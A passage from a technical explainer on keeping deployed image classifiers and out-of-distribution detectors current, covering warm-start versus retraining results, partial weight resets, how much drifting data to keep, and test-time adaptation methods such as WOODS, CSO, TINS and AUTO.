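The experiment also covers only one update and one OOD dataset, which never changed and looks nothing like the ID classes. An owner who updates every month might see small losses add up. Since Sricharan and colleagues give no error bars, we can't tell whether another pair of runs would show the same difference.

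### How five epochs were enough

In their main experiment, Sricharan and colleagues kept recomputing each input's penalty weight, β(x). They also tried freezing these weights at their values after epoch 40. Detection accuracy rose from 68% to 90% with frozen weights and to 99% with recomputed ones.

So about 70% of the improvement came from weights the old network could already supply. The rest came from the feedback loop described earlier, in which lower confidence and a larger penalty reinforce each other. Sricharan and colleagues left open whether the same loop can make a detector worse.

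They also published the average weights before and after the update, and these don't make sense as printed:

| | Labelled "ID" | Labelled "OOD" |
|---|---|---|
| After epoch 40 | 0.0114 | 0.0024 |
| After epoch 45 | 0.52 | 0.014 |

The paper defines the weight so that it should be high for OOD inputs and low for ID ones. With ten classes, its maximum is 0.54, for a uniform prediction. An average of 0.52 corresponds to a confidence of about 10.5%, and 0.014 to about 50%. Taken literally, these averages mean that the network ended up making almost uniform predictions for frogs and ships and much more confident ones for house numbers. A detector that accepts confident inputs would have accepted the house numbers and rejected the frogs, which contradicts an accuracy of 99.5%.

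The results are all consistent if the two labels are swapped. In that case, the old network gave house numbers an average weight of 0.0114 and CIFAR images 0.0024, a weak signal in the right direction. The update then multiplied the average weight by about 45 for house numbers and about 6 for CIFAR images.

The corrected figures also suggest that the update had the side effect of lowering the network's confidence in CIFAR images. After the update, the weights on these images averaged 0.014 with a standard deviation of only 0.006, so the network's confidence in a typical one was somewhere near 50%. Before the update, it must have been close to 100% for most of them. The AUPR hardly changed, because it depends mainly on the order of the probabilities. But an owner who kept rejecting everything below 90% confidence would now reject nearly all the ordinary traffic.

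### The warm-start gap

In this experiment, the labelled data stayed the same and only the unlabelled traffic was new. In many systems the labelled set grows too, in which case a warm start can do more harm.

The best-known evidence comes from Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained a network on a random half of a dataset until it had learned that half, then continued on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained a fresh network on the whole dataset from the start. These are the accuracies on images kept out of training, using Adam, a standard method for adjusting the weights:

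| Network and data | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

ResNet-18 is a common image network with 18 layers. Repeated runs of it on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.9 points, so the gap of 3.6 points there is unlikely to be chance. (The AUPR difference in the traffic experiment, by contrast, is about the size of this ordinary variation.)

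The warm-started ResNet fitted its training images as well as the fresh one but did worse on new images. A change in the data doesn't explain this, since both halves were random samples of the same collection. Warm-starting made logistic regression hardly any worse, probably because its loss has a single lowest point, which training approaches from any start. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and the starting point affects which of them it ends up with.

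Ash and Adams also added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained again after each addition. Warm starts were much faster, but their disadvantage grew as data accumulated. Stopping the initial training early didn't help much, because a few epochs on half the data were enough to hurt the final result.

They then tried different batch sizes and learning rates to see whether any would remove the problem. (The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights.) Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so in effect they had been trained from scratch.

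Penalties on large weights helped as well, but the same penalties also helped fresh networks, which stayed ahead.

### Unequal gradients and a partial reset

Ash and Adams found that images the network had already learned produced much smaller gradients than new ones. This follows from the loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If p is 99.9% for an old picture of a dog and 30% for a new one, the two gradients are 0.001 and 0.7. The new picture therefore has hundreds of times as much influence on the weight update, although the final network should do equally well on both kinds. A new network hasn't been trained on any of the images, so it doesn't start with this imbalance.

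Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", is a partial reset before each round of training:

θ ← λθ + noise

Here θ is a weight, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise is small and random. Setting λ to 1 and leaving out the noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting λ to 0 discards the old weights.

Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident but doesn't necessarily change its decisions. Suppose a network has three layers, no constant terms, and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If λ is 0.6, each layer shrinks the signal by that factor, so the logits are multiplied by 0.6³ = 0.216. An old image with logits of (10, 0, 0) now gets (2.16, 0, 0). The first class still wins, but its probability falls from 99.99% to 81%. The gradient on the image rises from about 0.0001 to 0.19, so the image has a meaningful influence on training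 again.

Larger networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A ResNet's normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network and largely make up for the shrinking, so only extreme shrinking damaged its decisions. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking also evened out the gradients, but it destroyed much of what the network had learned. Training then took far longer and still didn't close the whole gap.

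When images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrink and perturb with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and took much less time. Some smaller values of λ gave even higher accuracy but made training longer. This is good evidence that the starting weights cause the problem and that an owner can fix it without discarding them.

### Does the gap survive ordinary training?

Ash and Adams used no data augmentation and no learning-rate schedule in these experiments. Augmentation means randomly changing the training images on each pass, for example by flipping or shifting them a few pixels. A schedule changes the learning rate during training, usually lowering it towards the end. Both are routine, and leaving them out produces weak classifiers, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 78% accuracy, which few people would deploy.

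*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (2025) argues that this omission explains the earlier results. In its experiments with standard training schemes, warm-started models generalised no worse than cold-started ones. This held for networks trained from random weights, for fine-tuning of pre-trained models and for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. This is the most relevant result for an owner who already trains in the standard way, and it suggests the 3.6-point gap is a poor guide to what to expect.

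But augmentation doesn't always remove the gap. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, used much harsher conditions. They gave a network only a tenth of the data to begin with and replaced half of the labels with random ones. After 1,000 epochs of this, the network trained for 100 epochs on the whole dataset with correct labels. These are its accuracies on test images, next to those of fresh networks that skipped the initial training:

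| Data and network | Warm start | Fresh | Warm start, augmented | Fresh, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 44.2% | 50.0% | 51.1% | 55.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 11.5% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 46.3% |

(Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. ViT-Tiny and VGG-16 are two other kinds of image network.)

Warm-started networks still do worse than fresh ones when both are trained with augmentation. On CIFAR-10, they reach 84.0% and fresh ones reach 92.4%, a gap of 8.4 points, down from 13.1 without augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap is still more than 23 points. Lee and colleagues note that augmentation brought warm-started networks to about the level of fresh ones, but that is true only of fresh ones trained without it.

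These results are compatible with the 2025 finding, because standard training doesn't involve a thousand epochs on a small dataset with half the labels scrambled. But they show that augmentation doesn't always close the gap between a fine-tuned model and a new one. The size of the gap probably depends on how bad the initial training was.

Lee and colleagues tested this too, varying the amount of data and the share of random labels in the initial training. None of these runs used augmentation:

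| Initial training | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the images, correct labels | 74% | 18% |
| 40% of the images, correct labels | 77% | 36% |
| 80% of the images, correct labels | 81% | 42% |
| All images, correct labels | 81% | 43% |
| All images, 10% of labels random | 79% | 41% |
| All images, 50% of labels random | 75% | 30% |
| None (fresh network) | 83.5% | 43.9% |

On both datasets, initial training on only part of the data, or with some wrong labels, lowers final accuracy, even though the network later sees every image with its correct label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy still drops by two or three points when the initial training used all the data with correct labels. That drop may simply come from training for twice as long on the same unaugmented images.

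### Memorising too early

Researchers often call this problem a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network has become less able to learn from new data. Lee and colleagues point out that the term covers two failures: a network may no longer be able to fit new training data, or it may fit them and still do badly on unseen examples. Their warm-started ResNet had the second problem. It reached 99.8% accuracy on its training images, the same as the network trained from scratch.

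Keeping a network able to fit new data may not improve its test accuracy. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, none of four methods designed to preserve that ability, such as resetting units that have stopped responding, raised test accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and two lowered it by more than 2 points.

*DASH* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to memorised noise. For example, a network trained on only a few pictures of dogs might learn to recognise one of them by its patch of grass. Once the network classifies that picture correctly with near certainty, the picture's gradient almost disappears, so it does little to teach the network about ears and muzzles. More pictures arrive later, but by then the network has already learned to classify the old ones by noise such as the grass.

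This would explain most of the disagreement between the experiments. Memorising is easier with fewer images, and a thousand epochs leave plenty of time for it. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. Augmentation makes memorising harder because the patch of grass is in a slightly different place on each pass. The explanation also fits the success of shrink and perturb, which makes the network less certain about the old pictures, so it can learn from them again.

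### Weights that grow too large to move

A trained network may also keep its early behaviour because its weights tend to grow during training. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling all the weights in a layer can leave the output unchanged, but a step of a given size then changes the larger weights proportionally less. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the square of the weights' overall size for ordinary gradient descent, and by the size itself for Adam. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value with gradient descent and to half with Adam, even though the owner hasn't changed the learning rate setting.

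Their method rescales each layer's weights to their original overall size during training and raises the learning rate again when new data arrive. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by training networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, then for 70 more on all of them. The networks reached the same final accuracy whichever amount they started with. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well, so a learning-rate schedule alone was not enough to close the gap in this setting.

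An owner may not know when the data have changed, so Lyle and colleagues also tried an automatic method. It monitored the training loss with a standard test for sudden changes and raised the learning rate when the test detected one. This also closed the gap.

They got the idea from "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They trained a small network on addition with remainders, using a fifth of all possible sums. It got the training sums right almost immediately but failed on the others. Raising the effective learning rate enough made it learn the rule, even after several hundred thousand steps without improving on those other sums. This task is very different from classifying photographs, but the result supports the view that a network can replace memorised answers if training changes the weights enough.

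A gentler method shrinks the weights a little after every step. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, multiply each layer's weights by

c = (λ · initial size + (1 − λ) · current size) / current size

If a layer has grown from size 10 to size 20 and λ is 0.01, c is 0.995, so the layer shrinks by half a percent. The method also adjusts the constant terms so that this shrinking doesn't change the network's decisions.

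Oh and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on half of the data, then for 100 epochs on all of it. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, their method beat the others they compared, including shrink and perturb, while an ordinary penalty on large weights made no difference. In small networks, that penalty was generally enough for a warm-started network to beat one trained from scratch.

That last comparison unfairly favors warm starts, because the fresh network was trained without the penalty. In a separate test without a warm start, the same kind of penalty raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 71%, so it might have helped the fresh network just as much. As with augmentation, a fair test has to train both networks with the same methods.

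### Resets that keep more of the old network

Shrink and perturb treats all weights alike, and the owner has to choose how much to shrink them (λ). Shrinking too little doesn't fix the problem, and shrinking too much erases useful knowledge. Lee and colleagues got their best results from a strong reset that moved the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values. Combined with augmentation and a penalty on large weights, this reset raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 91.0%, close to the 92.4% of a new network trained with augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 37.6%, well short of the new network's 46.3%.

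They also proposed a method that needs no large reset. It keeps two copies of the network, called the Hare and the Tortoise. The Hare trains normally. After each step, the Tortoise moves 0.1% of the way towards the Hare, so it is roughly an average of the Hare's last thousand steps. Every ten epochs, the Hare restarts from the Tortoise's weights. This is meant to keep what is useful over a long time and discard what the Hare picked up by accident. With augmentation and a weight penalty, the method beat fresh networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, where the initial damage was greatest, the stronger reset did better.

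Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change that makes a network easy to train again. A layer's weights form a matrix W, which stretches some directions in its input and squashes others. After long training, this can become very uneven. FIRE replaces W with the closest matrix W̃ that does neither:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The exact answer is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which is slow to compute for large layers. FIRE approximates it by scaling W down and then repeating a step that changes each stretching factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For VGG-16, the reset takes 0.06 seconds.

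Han and colleagues tested FIRE on networks first trained for 1,000 epochs on a tenth of the data. It did better than the other methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but Shin and colleagues' method did better on CIFAR-100. When data arrived in ten stages, FIRE also avoided most of the sharp drop in accuracy that follows a full reset. That drop matters less if the owner can keep the old model in service until the new one is ready. These experiments used no augmentation, so they show that FIRE repairs a badly damaged network, but not that networks trained in the standard way need repair.

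In one of their tests, they trained a small language model, with about 0.1 billion weights, on text from Wikipedia and then on a mixture of that text and a larger collection of web pages. A model restarted from random weights for the second stage did clearly worse than one that continued from the old weights. The advantage of continuing shrank as the initial training got longer, but it didn't disappear. The old weights contained a lot that a restarted model couldn't learn in the time available.

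The size of the new dataset also matters. Ash and Adams trained networks on one image collection, then continued training them on another. When the second collection was small, this warm start often helped. With more data, fresh networks often did better, and when the two collections were very different, they were sometimes better at any size. Ash and Adams couldn't predict the size at which fresh networks became better. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better option both below and above that size.

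### What carries over to updates on traffic

A deployed classifier has usually been trained on all the labelled data its owner had, with reasonably clean labels. The closest condition that Lee and colleagues tested used all the images and no random labels in the initial training. Without augmentation, the warm-started network scored two or three points lower than the fresh one on CIFAR-10 and about one point lower on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it scored slightly higher, at 51% compared with 50%. The small loss that Sricharan and colleagues found is consistent with these results.

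The risk is greater if the classifier was launched with little data and updated as more came in, or if the owner trains on the model's own labels. On the busy day described earlier, nearly 10% of the accepted inputs were foxes or other foreign inputs labeled as dogs or cats. In the experiment with 10% random labels, the network lost about two points on both datasets compared with clean initial training, and correcting the labels later didn't undo the loss. Mislabeled foxes aren't random errors, so they could do more or less damage. But an owner who discovers such errors has a reason to reset the model or return to a version from before the errors entered the training data, rather than just fine-tune on corrected labels.

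Resets depend on having the old data, since the model has to relearn whatever the reset erased. Han and colleagues assume that all past data remain available. Lee and colleagues also tried ten rounds of training with storage for only 5,000 images. With that limit, the Hare and Tortoise kept its advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and came closer to the stronger reset on Tiny ImageNet, probably because it had less to relearn.

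The image experiments on warm starts measured accuracy on known classes, so they provide little evidence about detecting OOD inputs, which is half the purpose of a traffic update. A network can recover its accuracy after a partial reset and still give its scores on a different scale. The known classes in these experiments also did not change in appearance over time, whereas malware does.

In the example with three layers, the logits (10, 0, 0) have an energy of about −10 before shrinking. Shrinking raises the energy to about −2.4, so a detector with its threshold at −7 would flag an ordinary dog. Further training will lower the energy again, but not necessarily to its original level, so the owner needs to set the threshold again once training has finished.

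## What if the traffic changes again before the next update?

Updating the detector on traffic trains it on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that have already arrived. If last month's OOD inputs were foxes and next month's are badgers, the detector will have been trained to detect foxes. How well it detects badgers depends on how much of what it learned applies to OOD inputs in general.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this with WOODS, their method of accepting as little traffic as possible, using CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a π of 0.1. In some runs, the training traffic contained the same kind of OOD images as the test. In others, it contained 300K Random Images, a varied sample from a huge collection of small pictures, and the test used the five usual OOD datasets. The network let through 0.52% of new house numbers when the training traffic contained house numbers, and 71.67% when it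 contained random images instead.

The FPR95 figures below compare these runs with two detectors that don't use traffic data. One uses the energy score, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features are from the averages of the known classes, adjusted for how much those features normally vary.

| OOD test images | Energy, no traffic | Mahalanobis, no traffic | WOODS, same kind in traffic | WOODS, random images in traffic |
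|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 57.5% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 79.5% | 21.2% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 91.2% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 39.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 88.8% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 72.1% | 59.6% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

Training on the wrong images still beat the plain energy score on all five datasets. But it gave only about 30% of the improvement that the right images gave, and 17% for house numbers.

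The comparison is imperfect because the runs with matching images lasted 100 epochs and the others 50, though 50 more epochs would be very unlikely to close a gap of 71 points. A bigger problem is that random images are harder to learn from than house numbers, which all look alike. Even on new random images, the network trained on random images had an FPR95 of 55.5%. So the gap partly reflects how varied the training images were. Training on textures and testing on house numbers would be closer to the case of foxes followed by badgers.

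The problem does not show up in accuracy on the known classes, which was 75.64% with random images in the traffic, compared with 74.79% with matching images and 75.96% for the original classifier.

A change in traffic can also change which version of WOODS is the better choice. The version with a separate detector did best when the OOD images stayed the same, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected it to do worse than the energy version after a change. They report that it did in some of their experiments.

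### When the training traffic holds few foreign inputs

The OOD share of the training traffic matters even when the OOD inputs are the same kind as those in the test. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied this share, π, using random images as the OOD inputs in both the traffic and the test. They compared WOODS with outlier exposure, which here means applying the uniform-prediction penalty to all traffic.

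| π in training | Outlier exposure, FPR95 | WOODS, FPR95 | Outlier exposure, ID accuracy | WOODS, ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.33% | 62.48% | 73.63% | 75.92% |
| 0.1 | 72.18% | 55.51% | 73.53% | 75.64% |
| 0.2 | 65.40% | 49.87% | 72.89% | 75.26% |
| 0.5 | 53.70% | 45.00% | 73.00% | 75.72% |
| 1.0 | 44.29% | 45.61% | 74.99% | 75.60% |

When only 5% of traffic is OOD (π = 0.05), about 122 of the 128 traffic images in a batch are ID, so outlier exposure applies most of its penalty to the wrong images. This explains both its poor detection and its loss of two to three points of ID accuracy. WOODS loses less detection performance and ID accuracy because it limits false alarms and classification errors. When all traffic is OOD, those limits give no advantage, and the two methods perform about equally well.

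Raising the share of the wrong OOD images (π) from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered WOODS's FPR95 on house numbers only from 74.5% to 69.4%.

The method that Sricharan and colleagues proposed in 2018 assumes that traffic stays the same between updates. If it changes too fast for that, they advise using a method that ignores traffic, such as training on artificial outliers. They didn't test this advice, and artificial outliers did much worse than real traffic in their experiment, where the traffic didn't change.

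The WOODS results suggest that the advice applies only to extreme cases. In the house-number results, WOODS, which trains on traffic, misses roughly 0.5% of familiar kinds of OOD input and 72% of new kinds, while the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores traffic, misses roughly 58% of both. At those rates, WOODS misses fewer OOD inputs overall as long as at least a fifth of next month's are of a familiar kind. On the five-dataset averages, it misses fewer even if every kind is new. An owner whose past traffic was less varied than the random images should expect a worse result.

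### A handful of new examples at a time

New kinds of OOD input are often rare at first. The methods described so far learned from hundreds or thousands of OOD images before being tested, but a clinic might see only a few unusual scans in its first weeks with a new classifier.

*Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this situation. The first detector has only in-distribution images, without class labels. When a small batch of unlabelled traffic arrives, the current detector sorts all the traffic so far into in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and the next detector trains on the result. This repeats five or ten times.

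| ID images | OOD images | Steps | New images per step | OOD images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest X-rays | Chest X-rays showing disease | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| X-rays of fingers | X-rays of other parts of the hand and arm | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy retinas | Retinas with severe diabetic damage | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Their own method, CSO, begins with a score that needs few examples and gradually shifts to a trained classifier:

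s(x) = (1 − α) · s_few(x) + α · s_trained(x)

The weight α is the number of traffic images flagged so far divided by 300, capped at 1. The trained part is an ordinary image network that classifies images as ID or OOD. At each step, its training continues from the previous weights.

The few-example score compares distances:

s_few(x) = distance to ID images − λ · distance to flagged images

Each distance is the average Mahalanobis distance to the two nearest images, using features from a network trained to recognise everyday objects. An image far from the healthy scans and close to the flagged ones gets a high score. λ controls how much the flagged images count. CSO sets λ by drawing repeated random samples from each set and measuring how much the estimated spread of the features varies between samples. A small flagged set gives unstable estimates, so λ is low. With no flagged images, λ is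 zero and the score depends only on the healthy scans.

Doorenbos and colleagues measured AUROC and FPR95 after every step and averaged each over time. These are the means over the three collections, with AUROC in percent:

| Method | AUROC over time | FPR95 over time |
|---|---|---|
| CSO | 88.6% | 44.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring traffic | 84.7% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary two-class classifier | 79.5% | 59.1% |
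| SAL | 60.7% | 86.3% |

SAL, the gradient filter that did so well on CIFAR-100, comes last, 24 points below a detector that doesn't use the traffic. The ordinary two-class classifier also does worse than that detector.

One reason is that a network with millions of weights can distinguish ten diseased X-rays from thousands of healthy ones in many ways, most of them unrelated to disease. For example, it could rely on a mark in the corner of a few scans. With thousands of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, these chance differences mostly average out.

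Mistakes in the flagged set also matter more when it is small. The first batch of retinas has 45 healthy images and 5 diseased ones. The usual threshold flags 5% of the healthy images, or about two. The Mahalanobis detector misses 71% of diseased images, so it catches only one or two of the five. The first set of "OOD" training images is therefore probably more than half healthy.

SAL may have been at an extra disadvantage because its filter needs a classifier trained on labelled classes, and this benchmark has no class labels. With a few OOD inputs in its normal setting, SAL would probably do better than its score here suggests.

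Even correctly labeled OOD images can hurt detection when there are only a few. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Doorenbos and colleagues gave several detectors OOD images with correct labels. With five such images, a detector that subtracts one Mahalanobis distance from another, with no adjustment for sample size, had an AUROC of 84.7%, lower than the 86.0% the Mahalanobis detector scored with none. It needed ten images for a clear gain, to 89.9%. CSO's few-example score, which gives a small sample less weight, rose from 87.6% with no OOD images to 91.8% with five, so the adjustment seems to work.

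CSO's advantage varied with the type of image. On chest X-rays, its AUROC over time was 90.9%, against 85.3% for the Mahalanobis detector. On finger images, its lead was only one point. On retinal images, it beat the Mahalanobis detector by five points but came slightly behind another method that learns from traffic.

The benchmark covers only the start of the move to a trained classifier. If CSO flags every diseased chest X-ray and 5% of the healthy ones, it flags 120 images by the last step, so α reaches 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.12 for retinas. In both cases, the few-example score has more weight than the trained classifier at every step.

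The kind of OOD image also stays the same from step to step. If the traffic changed and badgers began to appear, there would again be few examples of the new kind at first. CSO doesn't account for this, because its α depends on the total number of flagged images, whatever their kind. After 300 foxes, it would rely entirely on a classifier trained on foxes, even though the few-example score would be useful again for the first badgers.

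### How much old data to keep

An owner could wait for more examples, but by then the older ones may be out of date. Learning theory gives a rule for this trade-off when the data change gradually.

Suppose examples arrive one at a time from a changing distribution, and the probability of any event changes by at most Δ between one example and the next. The owner trains on the latest n examples. If n is small, chance has a large effect on what the classifier learns. This adds an error of about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

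If n is large, many examples are old. An example that is k steps old comes from a distribution that differs from today's by up to kΔ. The average age is about n/2, so the error from drift is about Δn/2. Together,

error(n) ≈ √(d/n) + Δn/2

The best n is where the slope of this curve is zero:

√d / (2n^(3/2)) = Δ/2, so n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 100 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the best window is about 46,000 examples.

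| Examples used | Error from chance | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 46,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

"Error" here means the amount above that of the best classifier in the family. Using all million examples gives a larger error than using only the latest thousand. The window size only needs to be roughly right, since a window half or twice the ideal size raises the total error by only 11% to 14%. If the data change eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

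Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this line of work through Bartlett (1992) and Long (1998). Long proved that a learner can keep the error to the order of (dΔ)^(1/3), the same rate the best window gives. This rate is optimal up to a constant factor. Mazzetto and Upfal use Δn for the drift error instead of Δn/2, so their best window has the same form but a smaller constant, and is about 29,000 examples in this case.

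The older results require an upper limit on Δ, which owners rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal showed how to choose the window without one:

1. Start with the newest example, so r = 1.
2. Compare the newest r examples with the newest 2r. Over all classifiers in the family, find the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on the two sets.
3. If the difference is small enough to be chance, double r and repeat.
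4. If it's larger, or the data run out, train on the newest r.

The resulting error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The method can also handle a sudden jump, but it needs enough examples from after the jump to distinguish a real change from chance, so with only ten badgers it would probably still include the foxes in its window.

For a deployed neural network, the formula is more useful for estimating proportions than for calculating actual numbers. A large network can have a VC dimension in the millions. With d = 1,000,000 and the same Δ, the formula gives a total error of 1.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Step 2 would also require searching every possible setting of the weights. The theory also assumes labelled examples, and most traffic has no labels.

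If only a share π of the window is OOD, the chance error in learning about those inputs is closer to √(d/(πn)), and the same calculation gives a best window of (d/(πΔ²))^(1/3). At π = 0.01, that is about 215,000 inputs, of which about 2,150 are OOD, and the error is 4.6 times as large as before. This is only a rough extension of the theory, because it assumes that someone has picked out the OOD inputs. But it suggests that an owner should use a longer stretch of traffic to learn about rare OOD inputs than about common ones that change equally fast.

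### Gradual changes and jumps

Updating after every change doesn't guarantee a good detector either. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained networks through a series of periods, each with its own traffic. It started from SCONE, the extension of WOODS in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* that tries to accept noisy pictures of known classes, and added a penalty for sharp changes in the network's confidence between periods.

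The gradual tests used either photographs from ten successive periods or a century of American school portraits as ID data, and kept the OOD dataset the same. The penalty generally improved accuracy on noisy images. Its effect on detection was mixed for a convolutional network (the kind used in the WOODS experiments) and better for a vision transformer.

In the abrupt test, the ID data changed from CIFAR-10 to three other datasets in turn, while the OOD data changed from scenes to house numbers, then other scenes, then textures. FPR95 rose sharply after the first period, accuracy fell, and the penalty made no visible difference. This happened even though the training traffic in each period contained the new OOD dataset. Because the ID data changed at the same time, it's unclear how much of the damage came from the OOD inputs. But the test does show that smoothing confidence from one period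 to the next helps little when the periods have little in common.

Sekeh and Zhang (2026), in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, separate the harm done by the changing world from the harm done by the update:

change in error = [new model's error next period − old model's error next period] + [old model's error next period − old model's error this period]

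Suppose the old model's error is 10% this month, and next month it would be 14%, while the updated model's would be 17%. Four of the seven added points come from the change in traffic and three from the update. An owner can measure the two effects separately by keeping the old model and testing both models on labelled examples from the new period. In the WOODS experiment, the update helped on every dataset even when the OOD images were of the wrong kind, so a mismatched update isn't necessarily harmful.

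Sekeh and Zhang also propose adding a correction to each training step, based on a learned estimate of future missed OOD inputs. They prove that this beats ordinary training if the environment changes slowly and several other conditions hold, but they ran no experiments. One doubtful condition is that training steps which raise the energy of OOD inputs also tend to reduce future classification errors. Their check of this condition in a simple model has a sign error, and the case they say satisfies the condition actually violates it. In that model, if a fox has features like a dog's and the network already leans towards "dog", learning to recognise dogs better lowers the fox's energy and makes it look more familiar. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of OOD input that is hardest to detect.

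Old OOD inputs can also make new ones harder to detect. The detector in *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. It compares each picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of 2,000 unrelated labels. As traffic arrives, it learns up to 2,000 more descriptions from pictures that look OOD, without changing CLIP's weights. A picture that matches the unrelated labels or learned descriptions better than the class names is probably OOD.

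With ImageNet as the ID data, Yang and colleagues tested four OOD datasets one after another without clearing the learned descriptions in between. FPR95 averaged 14.11% over four different orders, compared with 6.72% when the descriptions were reset for each dataset. It rose most on textures, from about 10% when they came first to 37.18% when they came after wildlife and two collections of scenes. That was only a little better than the 43.56% of an earlier method with a fixed list.

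The trouble seems to be that once the detector has 2,000 descriptions, it keeps those least like the known classes. A description learned from wildlife can therefore keep out one learned from textures, even if no more wildlife arrives. The remedy is a waiting list for rejected descriptions. When the list reaches 2,000, the detector combines the better half of it with the current descriptions and keeps a random 2,000, so about a third are replacements. This lowered the average to 9.60% and the figure for textures when they came last to 22.84%.

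The damage depended on the earlier traffic. Without the waiting list, FPR95 on one collection of scenes was 20.16% after textures and wildlife, but 7.17% when the other collection of scenes had come before those two. Descriptions learned from earlier traffic are worth keeping if similar inputs return.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of OOD inputs, using 10,000 scenes as the OOD images each time and between 200 and 500,000 ID images. FPR95 rose from 2.47% with equal numbers of each to 12.22% with 50 ID images per scene. Since the number of OOD images stayed the same, a shortage of them can't explain the increase. The detector probably learned more "foreign" descriptions from ID images because there were more of those images.

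## Can the model be updated on every input as it arrives?

A classifier that is updated once a month may run for weeks without having trained on a new kind of input, such as a badger. Test-time adaptation nearly eliminates this delay by updating the model while it serves inputs, one at a time or in small batches. The updates are incremental, with little or no replay, and each relies on the model's own prediction of what the latest input is.

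### Learning from single images

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, built a detector that learns from one image at a time. Before deployment, AUTO records the maximum softmax probability on the training images and calculates the mean and standard deviation. The mean becomes an upper margin, and the point three standard deviations below it becomes a lower margin. For ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-100, these are 99.8% and 96.4%. AUTO then handles each arriving image as follows:

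1. The network classifies the image, and its highest class probability serves as the image's confidence.
2. If the confidence is above the upper margin, AUTO treats the image as ID and stores it in a memory, replacing the stored image of the same class. The memory holds one image per class and starts with random training images. The weights stay as they are.
3. If the confidence is between the margins, AUTO learns nothing from the image.
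4. If it is below the lower margin, AUTO treats the image as OOD and takes two training steps on it together with the memory. Only the last block of layers changes.
5. After flagging an image, AUTO averages its confidence into the lower margin.

The training steps reduce the sum

L = L_memory + L_uniform + 0.1 · L_consistency

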